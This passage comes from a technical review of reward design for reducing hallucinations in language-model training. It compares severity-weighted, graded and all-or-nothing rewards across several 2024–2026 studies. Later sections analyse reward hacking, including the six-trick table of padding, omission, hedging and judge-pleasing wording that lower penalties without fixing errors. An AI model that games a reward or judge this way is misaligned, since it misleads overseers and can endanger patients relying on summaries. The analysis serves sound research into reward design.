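| Steep steps, no negative values | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Gentle steps, all negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
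| Gentle steps, all positive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Any error counts the same | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| No reinforcement learning | | | | | 86.01 |

The standard weights, which experts use to grade translations, did no better than training without reinforcement learning. Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of their own rewards (8, 4, 2, 1) to the gradual steps between levels. This seems to be only part of the explanation, since gradual steps with negative values did no better in the table than the standard weights. When all the rewards are positive, every additional word adds to the score, even a critically wrong one. With the standard weights, an empty translation would score a perfect 0. Ramos and colleagues' rewards may therefore have worked partly because they discouraged the model from leaving things out.

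Human ratings show a smaller advantage for token-level rewards than the metric does. Two translators judged 200 English-to-German translations and rated the results of token-level and sentence-level rewards about equally. On a newer test with longer texts and a stronger model, translations produced after training with token-level rewards scored 2.3 points higher out of 100, with the clearest gains on long passages.

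### Severity in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The standard method treats a pair the same whether the worse answer contains a trivial slip or a dangerous error. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) adapts DPO for models that describe images. It combines the severity scores of the sentences in the worse answer and uses the result to prioritize critical hallucinations.

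*Beyond Seeing* (2026) tests a different way of including severity. The model has to prefer the better answer by a wider margin if the worse one is more severe:

loss = −log σ(β × (gap − λ × severity))

The gap measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more strongly the model prefers the better answer than it did before training. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A severe error in the worse answer raises the loss, so training widens the gap further.

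In the reported runs, β is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, so severity has very little effect. At the start of training, an error of the highest severity produces a training signal 2.5% stronger than an error of severity 0, and the difference never exceeds about 5%. A developer who wanted the model to learn mainly from critical errors would need a much larger λ.

### Rewarding captions claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) contains the clearest experiment on severity weights in reinforcement learning. It trains a model to write long image captions, which can go wrong by describing things that aren't in the image or by leaving things out.

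The judge is Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. It receives the image, the caption from the model in training and a reference caption that Gemini wrote earlier. It first lists the points on which the captions differ, such as the number of chairs or the color of an awning. It then checks each point against the image and decides which caption is right, if either. Because the reference is used only to find points to check, the judge can still mark the trained model's caption as correct when it contradicts the reference.

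The judge labels each error in either caption by type and gives it a severity from 1 to 3. It is told to give false statements a 3, missing or incomplete details a 2 and matters of style a 1. Severity therefore mostly repeats the error type, so a cushion described in the wrong color and a misread warning sign both get a 3. In practice, the weights determine how much an omission counts relative to a hallucination.

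The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. The paper combines the penalties in two ways:

actor-only reward = 1 − (model's penalties) / (largest weight × number of differences)

relative reward = 0.5 − 0.5 × (model's penalties − reference's penalties) / (largest weight × number of differences)

The fraction in the relative reward is always between −1 and 1. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, so a short, vague caption doesn't earn the maximum reward just because the judge finds nothing wrong with it.

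Suppose the judge finds ten differences. A caption with one false statement gets an actor-only reward of 1 − 1.6/16 = 0.90. A caption with two lapses of style gets 1 − 2/16 = 0.875, and one with three gets 1 − 3/16 = 0.81. Two or three small errors therefore lower the reward more than one grave error does.

Raising the largest weight doesn't make a grave error cost more, because the formula also divides by that weight. It makes the minor errors cheaper instead:

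| Weights | One false statement | Three lapses of style |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1, 5, 25 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Weights of 1, 5 and 25 would give the model almost no incentive to correct its style while it still made false statements. A false statement outweighs three lapses of style only if the largest weight is above 3, which is nearly twice the default.

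The relative reward encourages more detail, because a model can raise it by adding a correct detail that the reference lacks, which the judge may then record as an omission in the reference. Suppose the model's caption contains one false statement and the reference has two omissions. The model's penalties are 1.6 and the reference's are 2.5, so with ten differences the reward is about 0.53, slightly better than the 0.5 for a tie despite the false statement.

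### Compared with one overall grade

The researchers started with Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model that accepts images, and first trained it to imitate captions written by Gemini. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, using eight captions per image. For comparison, they trained other copies with a holistic reward, for which the same judge gave each caption an overall grade from 0 to 10. One version of this judge was given the reference caption, and the other was given only the image. All the runs used the same data and settings, and the researchers used the checkpoint from step 200 for every model because quality declined with further training.

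Gemini compared each model's captions with human-written captions for 160 images and counted hallucinations and missing facts. The holistic rewards reduced hallucinations quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference. The actor-only reward reduced hallucinations more steadily, without a large rise in missing facts. The relative reward produced the longest captions and kept missing facts low.

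The holistic judges had instructions to penalize hallucination more than omission, so the researchers asked for some of this caution. But the instructions didn't specify how much more, and an overall grade gives a developer no weight to adjust when the captions become too short.

Results on a public captioning test were similar. The average score was 69.5 before reinforcement learning. It rose to 71.5 with the relative reward, stayed about the same with the actor-only reward (69.3), and fell to 67.9 and 65.8 with the holistic rewards. On counting objects, the model trained with the relative reward scored 49.8, slightly above Gemini itself at 48.5, while the holistic reward without a reference lowered the score from 44.1 to 31.1. On general questions about images, the relative reward also did best, averaging 63.5, but the holistic reward with a reference (61.3) did slightly better than the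 actor-only reward (60.7).

### What changing the weights did

*ClaimDiff-RL* also trained the model with three sets of weights for the relative reward. These runs left out the hedging penalty that the full method uses to counter gaming.

| Weights for style, omission and false statement | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
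| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The direction is what the incentives predict. Suppose the reference correctly mentions a detail and the model has to decide whether to include its own best guess. Leaving it out costs the omission weight, and getting it wrong costs the weight for a false statement. If the small change in the number of differences is ignored, guessing pays when the chance of being right is above

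1 − omission weight / false-statement weight

With equal weights the threshold is 0, so the model should guess however unsure it is. The threshold is 22% with the default weights and 25% with the strongest weights. Even the strongest weights can therefore reward a guess that is probably wrong, which helps explain why the captions still contained more than one hallucination each.

Moving from equal weights to the default avoids 0.58 hallucinations per caption and adds 0.27 missing facts, or about 2.1 hallucinations avoided for each extra missing fact. Moving from the default to the strongest weights avoids 1.75 hallucinations for each extra missing fact. On these two counts, the default is the best of the three only for a reader who considers a missing fact between 1.75 and 2.1 times as bad as a hallucination. The strongest weights are best for anyone who thinks a hallucination is at least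 as bad as a missing fact.

The researchers chose the default weights mainly because they did best on a separate set of 3,000 images. There, the model's captions averaged 0.52 more errors than Gemini's own with the default weights, 0.92 more with equal weights and 0.86 more with the strongest. Differences of a few tenths on 160 images could be partly due to chance, but both counts moved steadily in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the weights control the balance between inventing and omitting.

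It is less clear how far to trust the counts themselves. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and agreed with 87% of them, but they checked only errors Gemini had reported, so this can't show how many it missed. GPT-5.2 also counted the errors in the same captions, and its counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.537 for hallucinations and 0.334 for missing facts. The two models therefore agree only loosely on which captions are worse, especially for omissions.

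The counts also depend on whether the judge sees a reference. When Gemini judged the same captions without the human-written references, the average number of hallucinations it found fell from 1.52 to 0.97, and the average number of missing facts fell from 0.80 to 0.44.

Gemini also wrote the captions that the model first learned to imitate, supplied the references for reinforcement learning, gave the rewards and did the main evaluation. A model could therefore do well on this evaluation by learning to write captions that Gemini rates highly, even if people didn't find them more accurate. Agreement between Gemini and GPT-5.2 on hallucinations was lower for the two models trained with the new rewards (about 0.46 and 0.45) than for the model before reinforcement learning (0.65). The paper attributes this drop to the remaining errors being subtler and harder to judge. That is plausible, but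 the drop could also occur if the models had adapted to Gemini's scoring.

### Rewards for text about people

Two other systems from 2026 use weighted penalties for text that describes or advises people. *Baichuan-M3* weights each medical claim by its salience, meaning its importance to the answer, though an important claim isn't always a dangerous one. The reward divides the weighted penalties by a total that is also weighted. If an important claim weighs 1 and a trivial one 0.1, draft D's 20 trivial claims reduce its error rate from draft A's 10% to 8.3%. A plain count would reduce it to 3.3%.

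Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KuaFu*, set their weights according to the harm an error does to the user. KuaFu is a system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that compresses records of what people read, watch and buy, then answers questions about their interests for advertising and recommendations. In the last stage of training, a judge compares each answer with the original records and looks for four types of error:

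| Error type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fabrication, such as an invented brand or number | 0.45 |
| Wrong date | 0.24 |
| Faulty logic or another distortion of a fact | 0.24 |
| Missed detection: a claim that the records contain nothing relevant when they do | 0.07 |

The reward is a bonus for completeness minus the weights of the error types present. The bonus is there so that the model can't avoid penalties by leaving out information. Each error type counts once per answer, so ten invented brands lower the reward by the same amount as one. A wrong date and a logical error together lower it by 0.48, slightly more than any number of fabrications would.

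On 1,000 test questions, the share of answers with a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%. Wrong dates fell by 8.5 percentage points and faulty logic by 5.5, while the share of fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%. Only missed detections increased, by 1.5 points. They have the lowest weight of any error, and the researchers intended the imbalance. Leaving the completeness bonus aside, naming an item has a lower average penalty than answering "none found" only if the probability that the item is real exceeds 0.45/(0.45 + 0.07), or about 87%.

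The evaluation is stronger than the one for the image captions because the main scorer, GPT-5.5, had no part in the reward. Opus-4.8 and human raters measured almost the same changes. GPT-5.5 measured a 29.0-point fall in fabrications, for example, and the human raters measured 28.4. The share of complete answers stayed at about 91.5%, so the trained model didn't become more accurate by answering less fully.

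Hui and colleagues didn't train a version with equal weights, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed. A reward that gave zero to any answer with an error might also have cut fabrications sharply, since a third of the original answers contained one.

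## Partial penalties compared with all-or-nothing rewards

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a text with no detected error and 0 to any other, so nobody has to choose severity weights. Researchers disagree about whether it trains better models than a graded reward. Supporters argue that partial credit lets a model raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes and stylistic preferences. Critics object that an all-or-nothing reward ignores severity, gives no training signal when every draft contains an error, and encourages models to say little.

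The objection about severity depends on what the alternative is:

| Reward | Draft A (overdose) | Draft B (three minor errors) |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Share of correct claims | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 − penalty points / 25 | 0 | 0.88 |

If GRPO compared only these two drafts, the all-or-nothing reward would provide no training signal. Rewarding the share of correct claims would be worse, because it would make the model more likely to write the overdose. Only the severity-weighted reward favors draft B. Most experiments on this question used graded rewards without severity weights, so they test partial credit in general and provide little evidence about severity scores.

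### How partial credit can go wrong

Training usually maximizes the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. If training reached the best possible result, the probability of each text would be proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose β is 0.001 and a judge gives one of two equally accurate summaries 0.01 more because of its style. The odds of that summary relative to the other would then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops long before the odds shift that far, but it moves them in the same direction. An all-or-nothing reward gives both summaries 1 and leaves their relative odds unchanged.

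*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues the opposite, that partial credit reduces noise. If a judge makes independent random mistakes on ten equally weighted criteria, the variance of the average is a tenth of the variance for one criterion. But a judge's preference for a certain style may affect all ten criteria in the same way, and averaging doesn't remove it.

A judge's random mistakes can do more damage under an all-or-nothing reward. If the judge checks claims one at a time and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones, a text with 30 correct claims has a 45% chance of getting 0. Under a graded reward, it would lose 2% on average.

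### The experiment that favors all-or-nothing

Chen and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on questions that people had asked chatbots. They stored up to ten web pages for each question. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the eight most relevant passages and gave it a score of 1 unless it found a contradiction. They instructed this larger model to accept omissions, as well as additions that the passages didn't contradict.

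For comparison, they trained other copies with VeriScore, a graded reward that splits the answer into claims and checks each one. They measured hallucinations on two tests with long answers, one about biographies, and two with short answers. AlpacaEval measures general quality by how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to another model's, adjusted for length.

| Model and reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval |
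|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

Training with VeriScore lowered the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 22.8%, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it by 1.4%. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore model wrote more superficial text, which they attribute to the fact that a model can raise its VeriScore by adding irrelevant facts or trivially true statements. The two rewards reduced hallucinations in the 8B model's long answers by much more similar amounts, and on the test that wasn't about biographies, the hallucination rates were almost identical (29.5% and 29.2%). For the 4B model, the gap in hallucinations was larger and the loss of quality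 was smaller.

Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps to prevent further loss of quality, while most other runs lasted 2,000. The shorter training may therefore explain some of the hallucinations that remained after the VeriScore runs, although longer training would probably have reduced quality further.

The large gap in short answers may be due more to refusals than to partial credit. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full all-or-nothing reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which introduced VeriScore as a training reward, divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with no claims therefore has a precision of 0, the same as a wrong answer. If Chen and colleagues' version did this too, it gave the model no reason to admit ignorance. After all-or-nothing training, the 8B model declined 55%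 of the questions on one test of obscure facts, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

The model shortened its long answers almost entirely by making fewer wrong claims. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5.

Chen and colleagues also tried three other rewards. One used the same Qwen3-32B judge but asked for a score from 0 to 10, and the model learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles. Of their comparisons, this one came closest to changing only the scale. But the instructions defined the score as the judge's confidence that the answer was free of errors, so a wrong dose and a wrong bus number could both get 0 if the judge was confident they were wrong.

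Another version of the reward gave 1 when VeriScore was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It also reduced general quality, so making a reward binary is not enough to prevent that loss. Part of the benefit seems to come from checking the whole answer for contradictions instead of scoring a list of claims.

### When every draft contains an error

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of drafts that all score 0. This happens much more often when drafts are long. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being right, errors are independent, and the model writes eight drafts. With 10 claims per draft, all eight contain an error, and so score 0, about 3% of the time. This rises to 71% with 30 claims and almost 100% with 100 claims.

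*SEVA* (2026), which trains models to check facts against sources, reports that learning effectively stopped for this reason under an all-or-nothing reward. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analyse the related case in which a model is rewarded only for a correct final answer. When correct answers are rare, the training signal is usually zero and occasionally large. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal. They instead score each sentence of the model's reasoning as 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither. Training can then discourage a false sentence even when every final answer is wrong.

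The cleanest comparison comes from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), in which software checks a mathematical proof that each computer program does what it should. The graded reward depends on how many of the required statements the model proves, while the all-or-nothing reward is given only if the model proves them all. With everything else the same, the model trained with the graded reward produced verified programs for 93.5% of the tasks, against 71.0% with the all-or-nothing reward. On a second task, repairing existing proofs, the rates were almost equal (76.7% and 75.2%).

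A model can't raise its score from proof-checking software by changing its style, so this result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues'. The two experiments suggest that partial credit helps most when the checker is reliable. It should also help more when complete success is rare, because a graded reward can still rank attempts that all fail. A checker of clinic summaries is less reliable than proof-checking software, but long summaries often contain at least one error, so they need partial credit more than short answers do.

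### When saying less is safest

An all-or-nothing reward gives a model no reason to add a claim it isn't certain of. If the rest of a draft has probability q of being free of errors, adding a claim with probability p of being right lowers the expected reward from q to qp. The confidence threshold is therefore 100% for every claim, whether it gives a bus number or a warfarin dose. If the draft probably contains an error already, q is small, so another error barely lowers the expected reward.

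Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured the effect on coverage. They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another small open model, with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a source document. Two larger models listed the required and optional points for each answer, and a third merged the lists. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence. A softer mixture combined three parts:

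0.5 × all-or-nothing reward + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

The last part is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model. Required points contribute up to 0.8 to the coverage score, and optional points can add another 0.2 at most once the answer includes all the required ones.

The table also shows a reward for coverage alone and two tests that differ from the training tasks. CL-bench scores answers against checklists, and the creative-writing score is the share of comparisons the model wins against a fixed opponent.

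| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Soft mixture | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| DeepSeek before training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.512 | 0.163 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
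| Soft mixture | 0.382 | 0.461 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Coverage only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

The all-or-nothing reward produced the most fully supported answers of the rewards in the table, but it reduced coverage and did badly on the two unfamiliar tests. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for very short ones. The soft mixture improved both models' scores in all four columns. Its advantage on CL-bench is partly to be expected, since training on one kind of checklist helps with another.

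Qwen's loss of coverage is less certain than it appears from the averages. One of the four tests they include asks for biographies without a source document. On that test, Qwen's coverage fell from about 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, even the reward for coverage alone, so the all-or-nothing rule can't be the main cause of that drop. On the other three tests, the all-or-nothing reward lowered average coverage only from 0.48 to 0.43, while the soft mixture raised it to 0.65.

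The DeepSeek model's coverage fell on all four tests. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the paper's per-test results for this model average 0.496 for full support and 0.223 for coverage. These figures differ slightly from those in the main table, but coverage still falls by more than a third.

### The mixture isn't a graded penalty

The soft mixture still contains an all-or-nothing term. The first unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 0.5, and the second doesn't lower it further. Wang and colleagues therefore showed that rewarding coverage as well as accuracy helps, but they didn't compare graded penalties for errors with all-or-nothing ones.

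Suppose a clinic summary has five required points, including the dose, and no optional ones. Leaving aside the preference term, a complete and correct summary earns 0.82. Draft A earns 0.26 if the judge treats its wrong dose as a missing point. Draft B earns 0.32 if it covers all five points. If the judge accepts any dose as covering the point, drafts A and B tie. Draft C, which leaves out the dose, earns more than draft B, at 0.76, if it covers the other four points.

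Rewarding coverage makes the model less cautious. If the rest of the summary is right, stating the dose has a higher expected reward than omitting it when the model is more than about 89% sure. Under the all-or-nothing reward alone, that threshold is 100%. But if the summary already contains an error, the 0.5 is already lost, and guessing the dose wrong can't reduce the reward further. A penalty that increased with each error and its severity would avoid this.

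A simpler mixture that weighted the all-or-nothing term and coverage equally worked surprisingly well on the DeepSeek model. The share of fully supported answers was 0.499, almost as high as with the all-or-nothing reward alone, and coverage was 0.457 instead of 0.163. However, the creative-writing score fell from the original model's 0.046 to 0.028. This loss would be acceptable for a system that writes only clinic summaries.

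### Why the two studies disagree

Chen and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing reward preserved useful content, but Wang and colleagues found that it made models remove it. One likely reason is that their rewards treat unsupported claims differently. Suppose a summary adds the standard advice to take warfarin at the same time every day, which the doctor didn't mention. Chen and colleagues' judge would accept the advice unless a passage contradicted it. Wang and colleagues' judge would mark it as unsupported, and the whole summary would get 0. Under this stricter rule, a model can easily earn the reward by deleting anything doubtful.

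The stricter rule is closer to the broad definition of hallucination, which suits medical records better. Chen and colleagues' favorable result therefore doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward would be safe for clinic notes.

Chen and colleagues also limited how far the model could drift. In one experiment, lowering β from 0.003 to 0.001 led the model to write short, uninformative answers. The right setting seems to depend on the model, since the 8B model kept its AlpacaEval score in their main run, which also used 0.001. They also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Wang and colleagues list no drift penalty among their training settings, and they used a learning rate three times as high.

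Limiting drift can't remove the pressure towards short texts. Suppose a model writes 4-claim and 30-claim summaries equally often, and each claim is 90% likely to be right. About 66% of the short summaries and 4% of the long ones are free of errors. If the model learned to write only the error-free summaries, in their original proportions, it would write short ones 94% of the time.

The studies also measured content differently. Chen and colleagues counted correct claims, but a biography can keep 8.6 correct claims and still lose the most important facts. Wang and colleagues checked for particular points, which is better for testing a summary that must include a drug dose. Neither study varied the definition of an error or the limit on drift on its own, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

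### A rerun with little difference

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with both kinds of reward as baselines for their own method. Like the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, their graded reward added terms for detail and relevance to the share of supported claims. They scored the results by combining precision with a measure of how many correct claims an answer contains.

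The two rewards led to scores less than 1 point apart on every model, and the all-or-nothing reward led to the higher score on three of the five. For Qwen3-8B, the combined score was 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the graded reward and 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward.

Neither reward came close to the improvement that Chen and colleagues reported. Their all-or-nothing training raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%, but in Luo and colleagues' rerun, precision fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two teams checked claims differently, and researchers may put less effort into tuning a baseline than into their own method. Even so, the rerun gives reason to doubt that all-or-nothing rewards work well without careful tuning.

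Luo and colleagues didn't report AlpacaEval scores, so they didn't test the finding that graded rewards reduce general quality. The terms for detail and relevance might have prevented some of that loss.

### All-or-nothing only for severe errors

One possible compromise gives 0 to any text with a critical error and grades the rest. With the weights of the running example, the reward could be

0 if there is a critical error, otherwise 1 − penalty points / 25, with a minimum of 0

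If the penalty for a missing dose is 5 points, draft B earns 0.88, draft C 0.80, and drafts A and D 0. Because a critical error adds 25 points, this is the same as capping the weighted sum at 25. When the rest of the summary is right, the model should state the dose if the dose is more than 80% likely to be correct. A developer who considers 80% too low for a blood thinner could reduce the penalty for a missing dose to 1 point, which would raise the threshold to 96%.

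This reward also gives a more regular training signal than the all-or-nothing one. If one draft in ten contains a critical error and the errors are independent, eight drafts in a group will almost never all fail. But an unclear recording could cause the same wrong dose in every draft. A model could exploit the graded part of the reward, but style and padding can't earn credit for a draft once the judge has found an overdose in it. This protection depends heavily on the judge finding the overdose and labeling it critical.

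Several systems use parts of this compromise:

- *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives weighted partial credit for most criteria, but a confirmed failure of certain kinds cancels that credit.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a similar gate for essential criteria. Its average score on 15 image tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward for the final answer alone, but the method also changed how the judge works, so the gain can't be credited to the gate.
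- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ends each group of medical criteria with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for that group. Points from other groups can still make up for the loss.
- *SARGO* (2026), a method for image descriptions, combines a penalty for the share of unsupported content with a penalty for having any at all. It also penalizes lost coverage.
- *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which trains customer-support systems, grades even the worst violations. Its penalty factor falls from 1 to 0.4 as severity rises, so an answer with the most severe violation keeps 40% of its reward.

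No published experiment appears to compare this compromise with both a fully graded and a fully all-or-nothing reward for hallucinations. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested severity weights but had no all-or-nothing version. A fair test would use the same judge and the same limit on drift for all three rewards, and would count critical errors, minor errors and missing facts separately. Chen and colleagues' judge already has to name the contradiction whenever it gives an answer 0, so their setup would need only a small change to have the judge rate the contradiction's severity too.

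## How a severity score can be gamed

A severity score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Training rewards any change that lowers the penalty, even if it doesn't improve the text, such as the padding in draft D.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

People usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

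In the regressional form, the proxy equals the true goal plus random error. A developer who picks the draft with the lowest penalty favors good drafts, but also drafts whose errors the judge happened to miss. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and the judge's errors are independent and both follow a bell curve:

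expected gain in quality = gain in score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a draft that scores 10 points better than average is really about 5 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error. It is also fairly harmless, because a better score still means a better text on average.

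Optimizing text for a severity score can do harm if the judge sometimes makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that over-optimizing a measure can be useless or harmful, depending on how common extreme errors are. Severity weights make some of the judge's errors larger. Missing a wrong bus number changes the score by 1 point, while missing an overdose changes it by 25.

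In the extremal form, optimization produces unusual cases in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A low error density is a reasonable sign of quality in ordinary clinic summaries of about ten claims, but a weak one in summaries with 100 mostly trivial claims.

The causal form arises when someone changes the proxy directly and this doesn't advance the goal. Suppose careful summaries tend to note when in the recording each fact came up, so a developer starts giving credit for time references. A model can then add a time to every claim, including the wrong dose, without correcting the dose.

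The adversarial form involves other people with their own goals. If a hospital ranks AI scribes by error density, a company that sells one could lower its density by tuning the scribe to write longer notes. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire, which they call cobra effects. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training on a severity score is similar because the reward itself creates the pressure to find loopholes.

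### Objectives that leave something out

A severity score that penalizes only false statements ignores coverage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when an objective leaves out something that people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine optimizes an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

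- more of each attribute is better for the person;
- the attributes compete for limited resources;
- the objective always rises with the attributes it mentions;
- the machine keeps going until the objective is as high as it can get.

If the process settles, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. A second theorem adds the conditions that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the person's overall welfare eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the designer includes.

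In one of their examples, the designer of a recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of both and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

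The mathematical model fits clinic summaries fairly well when the language model is unsure of the facts. Each extra claim then adds coverage but risks a penalty, so a score without a coverage term favors leaving claims out. When the language model is certain of a fact, stating it carries no risk of a penalty, so the score no longer favors omitting it. Unlike in the second theorem, the loss is limited because coverage can't fall below zero, but leaving out the warfarin dose is enough to make a summary dangerous.

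### When more optimization makes things worse

Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can optimize a proxy before results on the true goal get worse. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so in place of human raters they used a large reward model, which is a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They used its choices on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, with best-of-n or with reinforcement learning. The true score, given by the large model, rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score kept rising.

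For best-of-n, the true score followed the curve

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the drift from the original model, and a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks when d is a/2b and returns to zero when d is a/b, so the developer loses the whole gain at four times the drift at the peak. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d, and there the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the drift at the peak. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve to results with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

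Proxies gave better results when they were larger or had more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimization, but their true scores peaked at almost the same drift.

The GPT-3 models are now very old, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reviews later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In their own experiments, Aouad et al. used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true score that each could achieve with best-of-n.

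The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted almost as well. More data therefore makes a proxy only slightly safer to optimize.

Both studies used proxies for overall preference. A score that checks claims and weights the errors may peak earlier or later, so a developer would have to measure its curve separately.

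### Six ways to lower a penalty

The table shows six tricks applied to draft A, using the running example's weights and a penalty of 5 points for a missing dose. None of the tricks corrects the dose.

| Change to draft A | Effect on the score | What allows it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 trivial claims | Density falls from 2.5 to 0.83 | The formula divides by the number of claims | Observed with precision scores |
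| Leave out the dose | Penalty falls from 25 to 5 | An omission costs less than an error | Observed in training |
| Write "the dose may be 50 mg" | Penalty falls to 5 if the judge calls a hedged error major | The severity level depends on confidence | Reported in image captioning |
| Write "take your warfarin as directed" | Penalty falls to 5, or to 0 if the judge considers the dose covered | Claims that a judge can't check carry no penalty | Follows from the formula |
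| Make an error of a lighter class instead | Depends on the weights | Classes have different weights | Shifts observed, gaming inferred |
| Add "your pharmacist will confirm this" | Penalty falls if the judge lowers the severity level | The judge chooses the level that sets the weight | Wording effects observed on other scores |

### Padding

Dilution, or padding a text with obvious or repeated claims, has the best evidence. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect precision score by repeating ten times that he is human. They trained models to write obvious or repetitive text, and these models easily reached a precision above 80% while conveying no substantial knowledge. Because the researchers trained for this result, it shows that dilution can raise the score, but not that ordinary training would lead to it. However, Chen and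 colleagues' model also wrote more superficial text after training with VeriScore, which suggests that ordinary training can lead to dilution too.

The remedy in *CORE* is a filter between the step that extracts claims and the step that checks them. It keeps the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. The weight is

−log (probability of the claim, given what is obviously true of the subject)

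For a biography, the obvious facts might be that the person exists and breathes. In a clinic summary, a claim that the clinic has a waiting room might have a probability of 0.99 and so a weight of 0.01, while a claim that the warfarin dose is 50 mg might have a probability of 0.01 and a weight of 4.6. The filter also drops claims that the obvious facts already imply.

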